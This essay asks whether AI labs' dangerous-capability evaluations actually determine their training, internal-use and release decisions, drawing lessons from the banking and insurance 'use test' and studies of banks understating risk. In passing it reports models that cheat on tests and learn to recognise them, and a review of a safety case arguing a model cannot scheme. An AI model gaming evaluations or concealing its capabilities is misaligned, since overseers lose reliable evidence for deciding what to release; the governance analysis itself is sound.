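# Do safety evaluations govern AI labs' release and training decisions? Lessons from the banking "use test"

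## What does it mean for a safety evaluation to govern a decision?

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities, such as whether they could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Labs publish many of the results, and since September 2023 a growing number have also published policies on what they will do if a test finds a dangerous ability.

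A lab can run a safety test and publish the result without letting that result settle what it does next. One lab may test a model thoroughly, report the result carefully and release the model on a date it picked months before. A second lab may run the same test, get the same reassuring score and release its model on the same day. Their published documents would look alike, even though only the second lab was prepared to cancel its release if the score was bad.

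Outsiders have run into this difficulty. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a detailed argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers had not intended. Six outside reviewers later spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, and also read the company's safety policy and its published summary of the model. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), says they could not tell whether the company had used the argument in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as exploratory research.

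An evaluation governs a decision if a different result would have led to a different decision. Nobody can observe what a lab would have done with a different score, so a release after a good score is weak evidence either way, while a change of plan after a bad score is stronger evidence that the evaluation governed the decision. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Even a case like that leaves some doubt, since a lab short of computing power might have made the same choice whatever the tests found.

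The alternative result has to be one that could have occurred. If a test is so easy that every recent model gets full marks, no decision can depend on the score. The alternative decision can be a delay, a shorter customer list or closer monitoring, as well as a cancellation. If a lab would add a new filter after any bad score but would never move the release date, the evaluation governs the filter but not the date.

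Whether an evaluation governs a decision is also separate from whether it is accurate. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, described models that increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them. If a lab followed a score from such a model, a false score would govern its release decision.

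### From a test score to a safety case

Suppose a lab has trained a fictional new model, Harrier, and wants to know how much it could help with cyberattacks. The testers build 20 simulated company networks, give Harrier a fixed budget of time and computing power, and count the networks it breaks into without human help. This is a capability evaluation, which measures what the model can do, regardless of what the lab would later allow. The testers therefore have to draw out Harrier's full ability by giving it good tools and several attempts, and by disabling its refusals of such requests. Harrier breaks into nine of the 20 networks.

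A score of nine has no effect until someone compares it with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the lab has promised to strengthen its protections or stop. Most labs describe their thresholds in words. Among the twelve companies whose policies METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), xAI and Magic are unusual in relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. In its announcement *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI sets its highest cyber threshold at a model that can discover new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks, with no human directing it along the way. Someone has to judge whether a score of nine out of 20 simulated networks meets that description. Harrier's developer decided in writing, before testing, that five would be enough, so Harrier has crossed the threshold.

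The lab must now add safeguards, the measures that keep a dangerous ability from doing harm. It can train Harrier to refuse hacking requests, use a second program (a classifier) to block suspicious conversations, give access only to vetted security firms, and guard the model's files against theft. Then it tests again. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes tests of a model's bare ability, which help to anticipate the worst case, from tests with the safeguards in place, which show whether they work. Most companies report only one or the other, according to the paper. The nine networks determine how strong Harrier's safeguards need to be, and the repeat test determines whether they are strong enough. The danger that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk.

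A safety case pulls this material together. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can use a system safely enough in a particular setting. They divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective for Harrier might be to keep the yearly chance of a disaster below a set limit. In one illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable once the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million a year. The argument would be that Harrier can break into networks, but that the classifier stops outsiders from using this ability and monitoring catches the attempts that get through. The evidence would be test results and reports from people the lab has hired to attack the safeguards. The scope would limit the case to access through the lab's own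 servers, with the classifier always on and no major retraining. If Harrier had broken into two networks instead of nine, the lab could have argued more simply that the model is too weak to do serious harm.

A safety case, unlike a collection of test results, starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, so an inconclusive test counts against release. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe how a company could use one. A writer sends the case to a red team to find its faults, and either the red team or the eventual decision-maker can send it back. They concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, presents safety cases as an aspiration, and *Open Problems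 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats their suitability for such a fast-changing technology as unsettled.

A lab sets out the consequences of a score in its safety framework, its published policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it does about the results. A framework covers all of a lab's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one model in one setting. A typical framework consists largely of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments. For example, Harrier's developer might have written that if a model breaks into five of the 20 networks, then nobody outside the lab gets access until the safeguards pass their own test. Labs write their own frameworks and can change them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes substantial changes that Anthropic made in February 2026, and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after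 the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August.

### Four decisions

Harrier's score could bear on four separate decisions, and the same people do not always make them.

| Decision | What Harrier's score could change | Who typically decides |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a training run | Whether the lab trains Harrier further, or begins its successor, before containment and monitoring improve | The lab's leadership, including its heads of research |
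| Use the model internally | Which staff and automated systems may run Harrier, and how closely the lab watches them | The lab's leadership, with much left to individual teams |
| Release it | Whether outsiders get access, which outsiders, and behind which safeguards | Senior executives, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| Keep it available | Whether the lab restricts or withdraws Harrier after a new finding | The lab's leadership, sometimes under pressure from a government |

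Release decisions have the most formal procedure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Amazon's senior leaders review the report on safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision", according to the company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). At both companies, executives make the decision on advice from specialists. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request outside review of the company's risk reports (periodic documents on the overall risk of its models). This authority covers the assessment but not the release decision.

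Internal use has no launch day, and its boundaries are vaguer. Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro applied to "internal deployment", but the outside reviewers could not tell whether this meant certain teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies the company's risk assessment to released models but only "in some cases" to models used internally. An evaluation may therefore govern a release even though the lab's staff have already been using the model for weeks without anyone formally approving it.

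Labs make training decisions even earlier, before the finished model exists, so they have to rely on tests of previous models, of smaller runs or of a half-trained version. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it trained and tested on a smaller scale.

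After releasing a model, a lab has to keep deciding whether to leave it available, because users keep finding ways around its safeguards. Governments can also influence that decision. In June 2026, Anthropic's model Fable was offline, and the US administration required Anthropic to fix one such workaround before the model could return. *AI #173*, a commentary written a week into the outage, called this condition impossible to meet because a model that is good at writing secure code is inevitably good at finding flaws in code.

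News coverage can conflate these decisions. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to withhold it at signs of trouble. The essay came with news of a six-week delay at the company. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to the public release of the latest model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described a delay in training. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Johnson also quotes Amodei describing a pause in the general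 release of new models, because the misuse classifiers fell short, and a limit on the internal use of one model while testing continued. Training, internal use and release were each delayed or restricted, and the evidence behind one decision may not have been the evidence behind another.

### Three ways of failing to govern

A thorough and public evaluation can still fail to govern any decision, most simply because it comes too late. Suppose Harrier's developer has promised customers a date and gives the testers the final week. By the time they report nine networks, the contracts are signed and the engineers have moved on to the next model. Outside testers often work under such conditions. According to Axios, they may share a single access point with strict usage limits, and they cannot run large or thorough evaluations in the time they have before deployment. Whether a test comes too late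 depends on the decision. A test in the week before launch may be in time to stop the release, but it is certainly too late to govern the training run, and probably too late to govern the first months of internal use.

A lab can also bend the result to fit a decision it has already made. After seeing the score of nine, Harrier's developer might raise the threshold from five networks to ten, or set aside five of the nine break-ins on the grounds that those networks were unrealistically weak. Bending is hard to prove because either step could be justified, and hard to notice because the reported result and the decision agree. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for publishing scores that often look strong, usually without explaining why those scores indicate safety. Without that explanation, a reader cannot tell whether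 a lab bent the result.

A lab can have room to interpret the rule as well as the score. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI's framework had required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. Whether OpenAI broke its commitment depends on which reading is right, and no independent body exists to settle such a question before a release.

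Finally, a lab can override a result that everyone accepts. The report on Harrier states that the model crossed the threshold and that the safeguards failed their test, but the chief executive approves the release anyway, perhaps because a rival has just launched something similar. An override leaves a record, at least inside the company, so an investigator with access can find it more easily than a bent result. Not every override is an abuse, because tests can be wrong and someone has to be able to act on that. What matters is how often executives override results and why. If they do it whenever a result would block a launch, a different result would not have changed the decision, and the evaluation does not govern.

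Bank and insurance supervisors have faced a similar problem since the 2000s. They let some firms use their own statistical risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold to absorb losses. A firm benefits from a low risk estimate because it can then hold less capital, and it knows its own business better than the supervisor does. One of the supervisors' remedies was the use test, which requires the firm to make real use of the model in its own decisions as well. An AI lab is in a comparable position when it designs the tests for its own models, interprets the scores and stands to earn money from the release.

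## Why did regulators require banks and insurers to use their own risk models?

Banks and insurers must hold regulatory capital, which is money to absorb losses, in proportion to their measured risk. A firm that calculates this capital with its own risk model must also use that model to run its business, a requirement called the use test. The arithmetic of a bank loan shows why regulators added it.

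### What a bank's capital is for

A bank lends out money that it mostly owes to depositors and other creditors. If borrowers fail to repay, the bank's own funds, called capital, have to absorb the loss before the creditors do. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, works out how much capital banks should hold. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Committee notes that some borrowers default every year. A bank can forecast the average loss and cover it through the interest it charges and through provisions, which are sums set aside for bad loans. Capital covers the excess in a year when losses are much higher than average. Banks want to hold as little capital as they can, because holding less frees resources for profitable investment.

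Under the simplest rule, the regulator sets a risk weight for each type of loan. The risk weight is the percentage of the loan that counts towards the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the bank must hold capital worth at least 8% of that total. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s final UK rules in *PS1/26* (2026), many unsecured loans to small companies without a credit rating will carry a weight of 85%, regardless of how risky the bank considers the company.

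Basel II, the set of standards that the Committee issued in June 2004, gave banks another option. With a supervisor's permission, a bank could take the internal ratings-based approach, in which the weight depends on its own estimates. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the percentage of the debt that the bank would not recover, for instance by selling the borrower's property. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at that point. The expected loss is their product:

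EL = PD × LGD × EAD

On a £1 million loan with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%, the bank expects to lose £4,500 a year. Every bank on this approach estimates its own PDs, and those on the "advanced" version also estimate LGD and EAD.

The Committee itself wrote the formula that turns these estimates into capital. Slightly rearranged, it is:

capital per pound lent = LGD × (D − PD) × m

D is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse, and m adjusts for the remaining life of the loan. The formula derives D from the PD on the assumption that a single shared factor, roughly the state of the economy, affects all borrowers to some degree:

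D = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

N is the standard normal distribution function, G is its inverse, and R, which the Committee sets, measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. For a company with a PD of 1%, D is about 14%. Subtracting the PD removes the expected loss, which the loan's price and the provisions should already cover. If the loan has two and a half years to run, m is about 1.26, and the requirement is 0.45 × 0.13 × 1.26, or about 7.4% of the loan.

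A bank cannot alter this formula, but it controls the estimates that go into it, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether a PD of 1% is an honest estimate or a convenient one. Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers, each with a true PD of 2%, who default independently. The chance of at most one default in a given year is about 40%, so a year of results could easily seem to confirm the 1% estimate.

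### Paragraph 444 and the reasoning behind it

The Committee addressed this temptation in paragraph 444 of Basel II. A bank's ratings and its default and loss estimates must play "an essential role" in how it approves credit, manages risk, allocates capital internally and governs itself. The Committee does not accept a rating system that exists only to qualify for the internal approach and only supplies inputs to the capital formula. A bank may still use different estimates for different purposes. When it prices a loan, for example, it may want the chance of default over the loan's whole life instead of over one year. It must then document the difference and show its supervisor that it is reasonable.

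The Committee explained its reasoning in a September 2006 newsletter, *The IRB Use Test*. If a bank uses its estimates only to calculate capital, it has a reason to make them low and little reason to keep them accurate or up to date. Once its own decisions depend on the same estimates, errors cost it money and its staff have reason to complain about them. The supervisor can then have some confidence in the estimates because the bank has its own interest in getting them right. The Committee described the use test as a necessary supplement to validation, the process of checking that the estimates are sound.

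An earlier draft of Basel II had contained detailed, prescriptive language on internal use. The final text is looser, and the newsletter offers four principles for interpreting it:

- The bank carries the burden of proof. It must show which of its processes rely on the estimates, and whether they do so directly, partly or in some derived form.
- The use must be material enough to put continuous pressure on the quality of the estimates, although they need not be the only input to a decision, or even the main one.
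- A bank whose internal figures differ from its regulatory ones can reassure its supervisor by explaining the gap and showing a clear link between the two, such as shared data, computer systems, models or quality checks.
- The supervisor should judge the bank as a whole and give more weight to the processes that matter most to its decisions. A shortfall in one process does not by itself mean that the bank fails.

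Supervisors should be able to see a bank using its risk estimates in three areas. The first is strategy and planning, including decisions about acquisitions and new products. The second is managing credit exposures, which includes approving and pricing loans, setting limits and determining staff pay. The third is reporting to the rest of the organisation. Use in any of these areas counts as evidence, but a supervisor may ask a bank to explain why it does not use the estimates in one of them.

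According to the newsletter, supervisors should also worry if a bank calculates the estimates solely for regulatory purposes, has internal processes that would probably miss a decline in their quality, uses less or poorer data for them than for its internal figures, or has no process for improving them. The last warning sign, and the most direct evidence of gaming, is that the bank has used its freedom in designing a rating system to produce artificially low capital requirements that are inconsistent with how it measures credit risk for itself. In a bank that passes the test, supervisors expect evidence that staff have challenged the estimates. A loan officer's written objection to a rating is better evidence that the bank uses its estimates than a policy document is, because people rarely dispute ratings that don't affect decisions.

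The phrase "essential role" was still open to interpretation, and Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, defined it more strictly in *The use test for internal ratings-based approaches under Basel II* (2006). Information from the rating system had to have a "direct and observable influence" on internal decisions, and a bank that consulted its ratings only as reference material would not normally pass. The HKMA wanted to see a clear relationship between ratings and decisions, users who could explain what they did with the information, policies approved by senior management or the board, and regular internal audits of whether practice followed policy.

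The phrase "direct and observable influence" comes closer than any other supervisory language to requiring that the estimates govern the bank's decisions. Even so, the HKMA, which listed more than a dozen areas of use in its manual, accepted that banks could not manage them all in the early years. A bank could begin with credit approval, credit monitoring and reporting to senior management and the board, as long as it had a definite plan to extend use to most of the others. The required minimum did not include pricing.

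### When under-reporting pays

Suppose a bank makes a £1 million loan to a company, with an LGD of 45% and two and a half years to run. The true PD is 2%, but the bank reports 1%. The risk weights below for both PDs come from an illustrative table that the Basel Committee attached to Basel II. The remaining rows follow from the 8% requirement and an assumption that each pound of capital costs the bank 10 pence a year.

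| | At the reported PD of 1% | At the true PD of 2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 92.32% | 114.86% | 22.54 points |
| Capital required | £73,856 | £91,888 | £18,032 |
| Yearly cost of that capital | £7,386 | £9,189 | £1,803 |
| Expected loss per year | £4,500 | £9,000 | £4,500 |

The bank saves £1,803 a year by reporting 1%. If it also uses 1% to set the interest rate, it charges the borrower £4,500 a year too little for the risk of default, leaving it £2,697 a year worse off on average. It would break even only if capital cost about 25% a year.

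Under-reporting becomes profitable if the bank keeps two sets of figures. It can price the loan at 2%, report 1% to the supervisor, and keep the whole £1,803 without an offsetting loss. The deterrent therefore depends on the bank using the same figure for pricing and reporting. If the reported figure only partly determines the price, the deterrent weakens in proportion. When the bank prices on a weighted average of the reported and true figures, under-reporting becomes profitable once the reported figure has less than about 40% of the weight. A bank could fall below that level and still argue that its estimates played an essential role, since the Committee did not require them to be the main input.

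The example leaves out a Basel Committee rule that makes banks compare their provisions with the expected loss from their estimates. Any shortfall in provisions adds to the capital requirement, so a lower PD might save up to another £4,500 of capital. At 10%, that is worth £450 a year, which does not change the outcome.

The type of borrower matters more. Doubling the PD doubles the expected loss, but in this example it raises the capital requirement by only about a quarter. For very safe borrowers, the capital requirement is much more sensitive to the PD. If the true PD is 0.10% and the bank reports 0.05%, then by the same table it saves £800 a year on a £1 million loan, while the price leaves out only £225 of expected loss. The bank also gains by reporting half of a true PD of 0.50%, which saves £1,611 and leaves out £1,125, but not by reporting half of a true PD of 1%. A bank could therefore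 use a single PD for both pricing and capital on loans to strong companies and still gain by setting it too low.

A bank can close this gap by charging each borrower for the capital behind the loan, calculated from the same PD. An understated PD then lowers that charge too, so the borrower receives the saving and the bank bears the expected loss it failed to charge for, whatever the level of risk. Whether the use test deters banks from understating PDs for safe borrowers therefore depends on whether they price loans this way, which paragraph 444 leaves to them. Statistical checks also work worst on loans to these borrowers. In its current guidance, *Credit risk* (2026), the Basel Committee warns that where defaults are rare, comparing estimates with outcomes may give only weak evidence that a rating system is accurate.

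Using the same risk estimate for lending can give a bank some reason to keep it accurate. If a bank understates the probability of default (PD) to reduce its capital requirement and also approves loans on that figure, it will accept borrowers it should have turned away, and their defaults will eventually cost it money. But the loss comes later than the capital saving, and the people who chose the estimate may have left by then.

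Because banks may use different figures for pricing, it is harder to detect a bank that reports one estimate of risk to its supervisor and relies on another itself. A constant probability of default of 1% a year comes to almost exactly 2% over two years. A bank with 1% in its regulatory return and 2% in its pricing system may therefore be honest, if the second figure covers two years, or it may be hiding half the risk. The supervisor has to ask how the bank gets from one figure to the other, which is why the Committee wanted banks to demonstrate the relationship as well as declare the difference.

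The requirement that one result serve both purposes is easier to apply to AI labs than the financial penalty is. The developer of the fictional model Harrier could release it sooner and with cheaper safeguards by understating its hacking ability. Much of the damage from a later attack would fall on other people, whereas a bank that underprices a loan bears the loss itself. A use test for labs would still let an outsider compare the evaluation a lab publishes with the one its staff rely on, and ask the lab to explain any difference.

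### How the insurers' version differs

Article 120 of the EU's Solvency II directive (*Directive 2009/138/EC*) sets a separate use test for insurers. An insurer's internal model can calculate its capital requirement directly, whereas a bank's estimates only feed into the regulator's formula. The insurer must show that it uses the model widely and that the model plays an important role in its system of governance, particularly in managing risk, making decisions, and assessing and allocating capital. The board or equivalent body is responsible for keeping the model suited to the company's actual risks.

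Unlike paragraph 444, Article 120 also requires the insurer to calculate its capital requirement with the model about as often as it uses the model for other purposes. If an insurer says it relies on the model every quarter to decide how much risk to pass on to other insurers, but calculates its capital requirement from the model only once a year, the supervisor can reasonably ask what the quarterly decisions rest on. The rule makes it harder to use a model for an annual filing and ignore it the rest of the year. An AI lab would break a similar rule if it evaluated a model only in the week before release, after months of widening its staff's access to that model.

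Article 226 of the regulation that implements Solvency II sets nine conditions, and an insurer must meet all of them. A bank's supervisor, by contrast, makes an overall judgment and can excuse a shortcoming. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, reproduces Article 226 in its online rulebook under the heading *Support of decision-making and integration with risk management*.

Several of the conditions concern who sees the model's results and when. The board must regularly discuss the model and its results, and internal risk reports must include the relevant outputs. The model must also support the relevant decisions, including the choice of business strategy, and the insurer must take the results into account when it sets its risk tolerance limits. An insurer can document all of this with minutes and reports, but its board can discuss the results regularly without acting on them.

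Two other conditions are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. The insurer must use the model to assess potential decisions whose effect could be material, including their effect on expected profit and on how much that profit might vary. Because this analysis must come before the decision, a supervisor can compare the dates of the two. The model's measurements and ranking of risks must also "trigger risk management actions where relevant". An insurer that could not name any action its model had triggered would have difficulty meeting this condition, although it could argue that no action had been relevant.

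The remaining conditions keep the model consistent with the business. It must cover every material, quantifiable risk within its scope, and the insurer must have a policy for changing the model when the insurer's risk management changes. If validation shows that the model breaks the rules, the insurer must change it as soon as possible. An insurer therefore cannot base decisions on a model while leaving known faults in place. This matters because a firm can pass a use test even if the numbers it acts on are wrong.

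### What the current rules keep

The use test has remained in the banking rules through two decades of revisions. The Basel Committee's current standard retains paragraph 444 almost word for word, including the permission to use different estimates if the bank documents and justifies them. A bank must also show that it used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years before it qualified, so it cannot adopt one just for the application. Whoever approves a rating must not stand to benefit directly from the loan. If staff replace a model's rating with their own judgement, the bank must identify each override and track those loans' performance separately, which lets it learn whether the staff's ratings or the model's were more accurate. The 2026 guidance repeats the newsletter's four principles, its warning signs and the core of its argument about incentives.

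New UK rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The PRA delayed them by a year because it was unsure when other major jurisdictions would adopt the same standards. *Use and experience tests* (2024), which sets out the PRA's expectations for the use test, keeps the phrase "essential role" and again requires banks to justify any difference between internal and regulatory figures. The PRA will normally accept a difference that arises because the internal figure omits a margin for uncertainty, a regulatory minimum or an adjustment for economic downturns. All of these raise the regulatory figure, so a bank can use them to justify an internal estimate that is lower than its regulatory one, but it needs another justification if the internal estimate is higher, as in the loan example.

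The PRA adds that the way a bank ranks its borrowers by risk for capital purposes must play an essential role in the ranking it uses for its own decisions. This would expose a bank that reported a borrower as safe but treated it as risky when deciding whether to lend, though not one that halved every probability of default it reported, because the order would stay the same. To detect that, the supervisor has to rely on the bank's justification for the difference between the probabilities it reports and those it uses itself. One reason the PRA gives for the wider reform is the "worrying degree of variability" that the Basel Committee had found in banks' calculations of risk weights by 2017, when the use test had already been in force for a decade.

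## Did the requirement keep banks' risk estimates honest?

The requirement mostly did not keep risk estimates honest at the banks economists could check. The estimates separated safe borrowers from risky ones, but they tended to be too low, and they were lower at banks short of capital. In Germany, supervisors had approved the models only after the banks had used them internally for years. Regulators have kept the use test but now rely more on limits to how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement.

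### Low reported risk, high interest rates

The most detailed evidence comes from Germany. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines company loans from 2008 to 2012 in the central bank's credit register, which covers exposures of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 applied to use their own risk estimates, and those 45 held about half the loans. They switched one portfolio at a time because the supervisor had to approve the models for each. To win approval, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for three years and that the model was suitable for managing credit risk.

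During the changeover, the same bank therefore reported probabilities of default (PDs) both for approved portfolios, where a lower PD reduced the capital requirement, and for portfolios still awaiting approval, where the PD had no effect on capital. Approved models should have been at least as accurate as the others, since banks started with the portfolios they had the most data on and supervisors held back the weaker models.

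| | Portfolios awaiting approval (PD has no effect on capital) | Approved portfolios (PD determines capital) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported PD | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

In each of the five years, which included a recession and a recovery, PDs in the approved portfolios were lower than the default rates that followed. In the other portfolios, PDs matched defaults in the first year and slightly overstated them afterwards.

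These averages could reflect different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where one bank held the loan in an approved portfolio and the other did not. Both banks were estimating the same company's PD, but the estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it determined the capital requirement. For a typical borrower, correcting a gap of that size would raise that requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

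Interest rates are evidence of what the banks believed, because a wrong price loses a bank money or customers, while reporting a low PD has no immediate cost. Even for the same company in the same year, loans in approved portfolios carried higher rates, although their reported PDs were lower. If the banks had used one estimate for both reporting and pricing, a lower PD would normally have meant a lower rate. This suggests that they kept two sets of numbers, as in the earlier example of a bank that prices a loan at 2% and reports 1%. The banks' later losses were consistent with the higher rates. Once Behn and colleagues included the banks' later corrections, loss rates were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher in the approved portfolios, not far from the 0.9-point gap in average interest rates.

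Loan officers may have known things about a borrower that the model left out and used them only in setting the interest rate, so the second set of numbers need not have been a hidden database. Interest rates also reflect collateral, the length of the loan and how easily the customer could borrow elsewhere. The register did not record rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment patterns and company accounts, which they could do for only 11,759 yearly loan records. The evidence from interest rates bears directly on the question but comes from a much smaller sample than the evidence on PDs and defaults.

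At an AI lab, the equivalent of the high interest rate would be to bar most staff from using a model that the lab's published evaluation had found to pose little danger.

### Where the German estimates were furthest off

Behn and colleagues also divided the approved loans into four equal groups by reported PD. In the safest group, the average PD was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted, about nine times the reported level. Actual defaults were 4.5 times the reported level in the next group, 2.7 times in the third and 1.2 times in the riskiest. The banks proportionally understated risk most for very safe borrowers, where a lower PD saves the most capital.

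Honest errors could produce part of this pattern. If a bank's estimates were right on average but contained random mistakes, the lowest ones would tend to be too low and the highest too high. In Germany, however, estimates were too low even in the highest group. Replacing reported PDs with actual default rates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more than the banks held against the unsecured part of these loans. Most of that increase would have come from the safest group.

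Banks with less capital understated probabilities of default (PDs) more, as did banks that earned more of their income from lending. Both reported lower PDs than other banks did for the same company in the same year. Larger banks understated PDs less, which does not fit the simple explanation that the most sophisticated banks gamed the rules most.

Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks cut the estimated default probabilities of existing customers once a portfolio won approval, a change that supervisors would have noticed. The gap came mainly from new loans. In approved portfolios, the estimates for loans made in the year after the 2007 reform understated defaults by more than the estimates for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans outside the approved portfolios showed no such change. Banks could have produced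 this result without falsifying anything, by leaving unfavourable information out of the inputs or by lending more to companies whose risk their models happened to underestimate.

Several other explanations are possible:

- **The winner's curse.** The bank with the most optimistic view of a company is the likeliest to win its business, so the PDs on new loans would be too low even if every bank was sincere. This explains why new loans were worse, but a sincerely optimistic bank would have charged lower interest rates.
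- **Rigid rules.** Banks had to keep to their approved models, and too many manual corrections would attract the supervisor's attention, whereas they could change interest rates freely. Behn and colleagues answer that the mismatch between risk weights and losses was worse under the advanced approach, which gives banks more discretion. This is only a partial answer, since the understatement of PDs themselves was larger under the simpler approach in the last three years.
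- **Tolerant supervisors.** Officials may have known about the low estimates and accepted them to encourage lending. Behn and colleagues consider this unlikely because regulators later spoke of the problem as both surprising and unwelcome.

If the winner's curse or rigid rules explain the low estimates, the banks would be less to blame, but the estimates would still be too low. Either explanation would also be evidence against the theory behind the use test, since relying on the estimates did not lead the banks to correct them.

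Supervisors could easily have missed the pattern. They examined each model separately, with too few defaults to draw firm conclusions, and they did not see the interest rates on individual loans. The best evidence that banks had two sets of numbers was in the banks' own files.

Banks' risk estimates also became more favourable when a later accounting change made more depend on them. Under IFRS 9, a set of international accounting rules, the amount a bank must set aside for future losses can depend on its internal rating of the borrower. Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues (2022) found in *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model* that German banks subject to the new rules gave better ratings to the same borrowers.

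### Fifteen banks and the same borrowers

In the United States, banks often share a large loan, and federal agencies collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's probability of default (PD). *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses these records to compare 15 banks' PDs on 14,870 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. It measures how far each bank's PD was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter.

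The differences between banks were consistent. One bank's probability-of-default estimates (PDs) were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital reported lower PDs, by an average of 0.07 points for each percentage point by which their main capital ratio was lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap in PDs between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by about a third.

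Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that its risk estimates moved with its capital, so the link does not arise only because banks with little capital are less cautious by nature. The link was stronger for large loans, which affect the capital requirement more, and for privately held borrowers, for which there is less public information to check a bank's estimate against.

The same study offers a test of whether banks used their estimates in pricing. Among the banks that led these loans and were central to setting the interest rate, the PD reported to the regulator explained less of the rate when the bank had little capital. This suggests that banks with little capital relied less on the reported PD when pricing loans.

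This research compares banks' estimates with one another, not with later defaults, so it cannot show whose estimates were right. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital, although they had reason to prepare models that later would. The American evidence is also mixed. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that PDs varied widely across nine large banks, but that only a few banks were systematically high or low. It found consistent differences in LGD, the loss if a borrower defaults, whereas Plosser and Santos found no link between LGD and a bank's capital. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes the disagreement over PDs partly to banks' incentives and partly to differences in their models and access to private information.

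The German and American studies also disagree about on which loans banks understate risk most. Behn and colleagues found the largest bias among the safest borrowers. Their explanation is that a small cut in a low PD saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found that weak banks understated risk more on risky loans. Their explanation is that a risky loan needs a larger cut to save the same amount. Both explanations rely on the same curve in the capital formula. Because this reasoning can explain opposite results, neither result supports it much. The link between low estimates and scarce capital is stronger evidence, and it appears in both countries.

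### Trading losses that exceeded the forecasts

Trading tests a bank's risk estimates faster than lending does, because the bank learns every evening how much it made or lost. Banks report a value-at-risk (VaR) figure, the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and call any larger loss an exception. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter, however risky the bank is.

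Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, gathered 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks' risk estimates were cautious in calm markets and much too low in the crisis. Exceptions, which are days when a bank's trading loss exceeded its risk estimate, averaged 0.09 per quarter before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. The overall average of 0.54 looks good only because it combines these periods.

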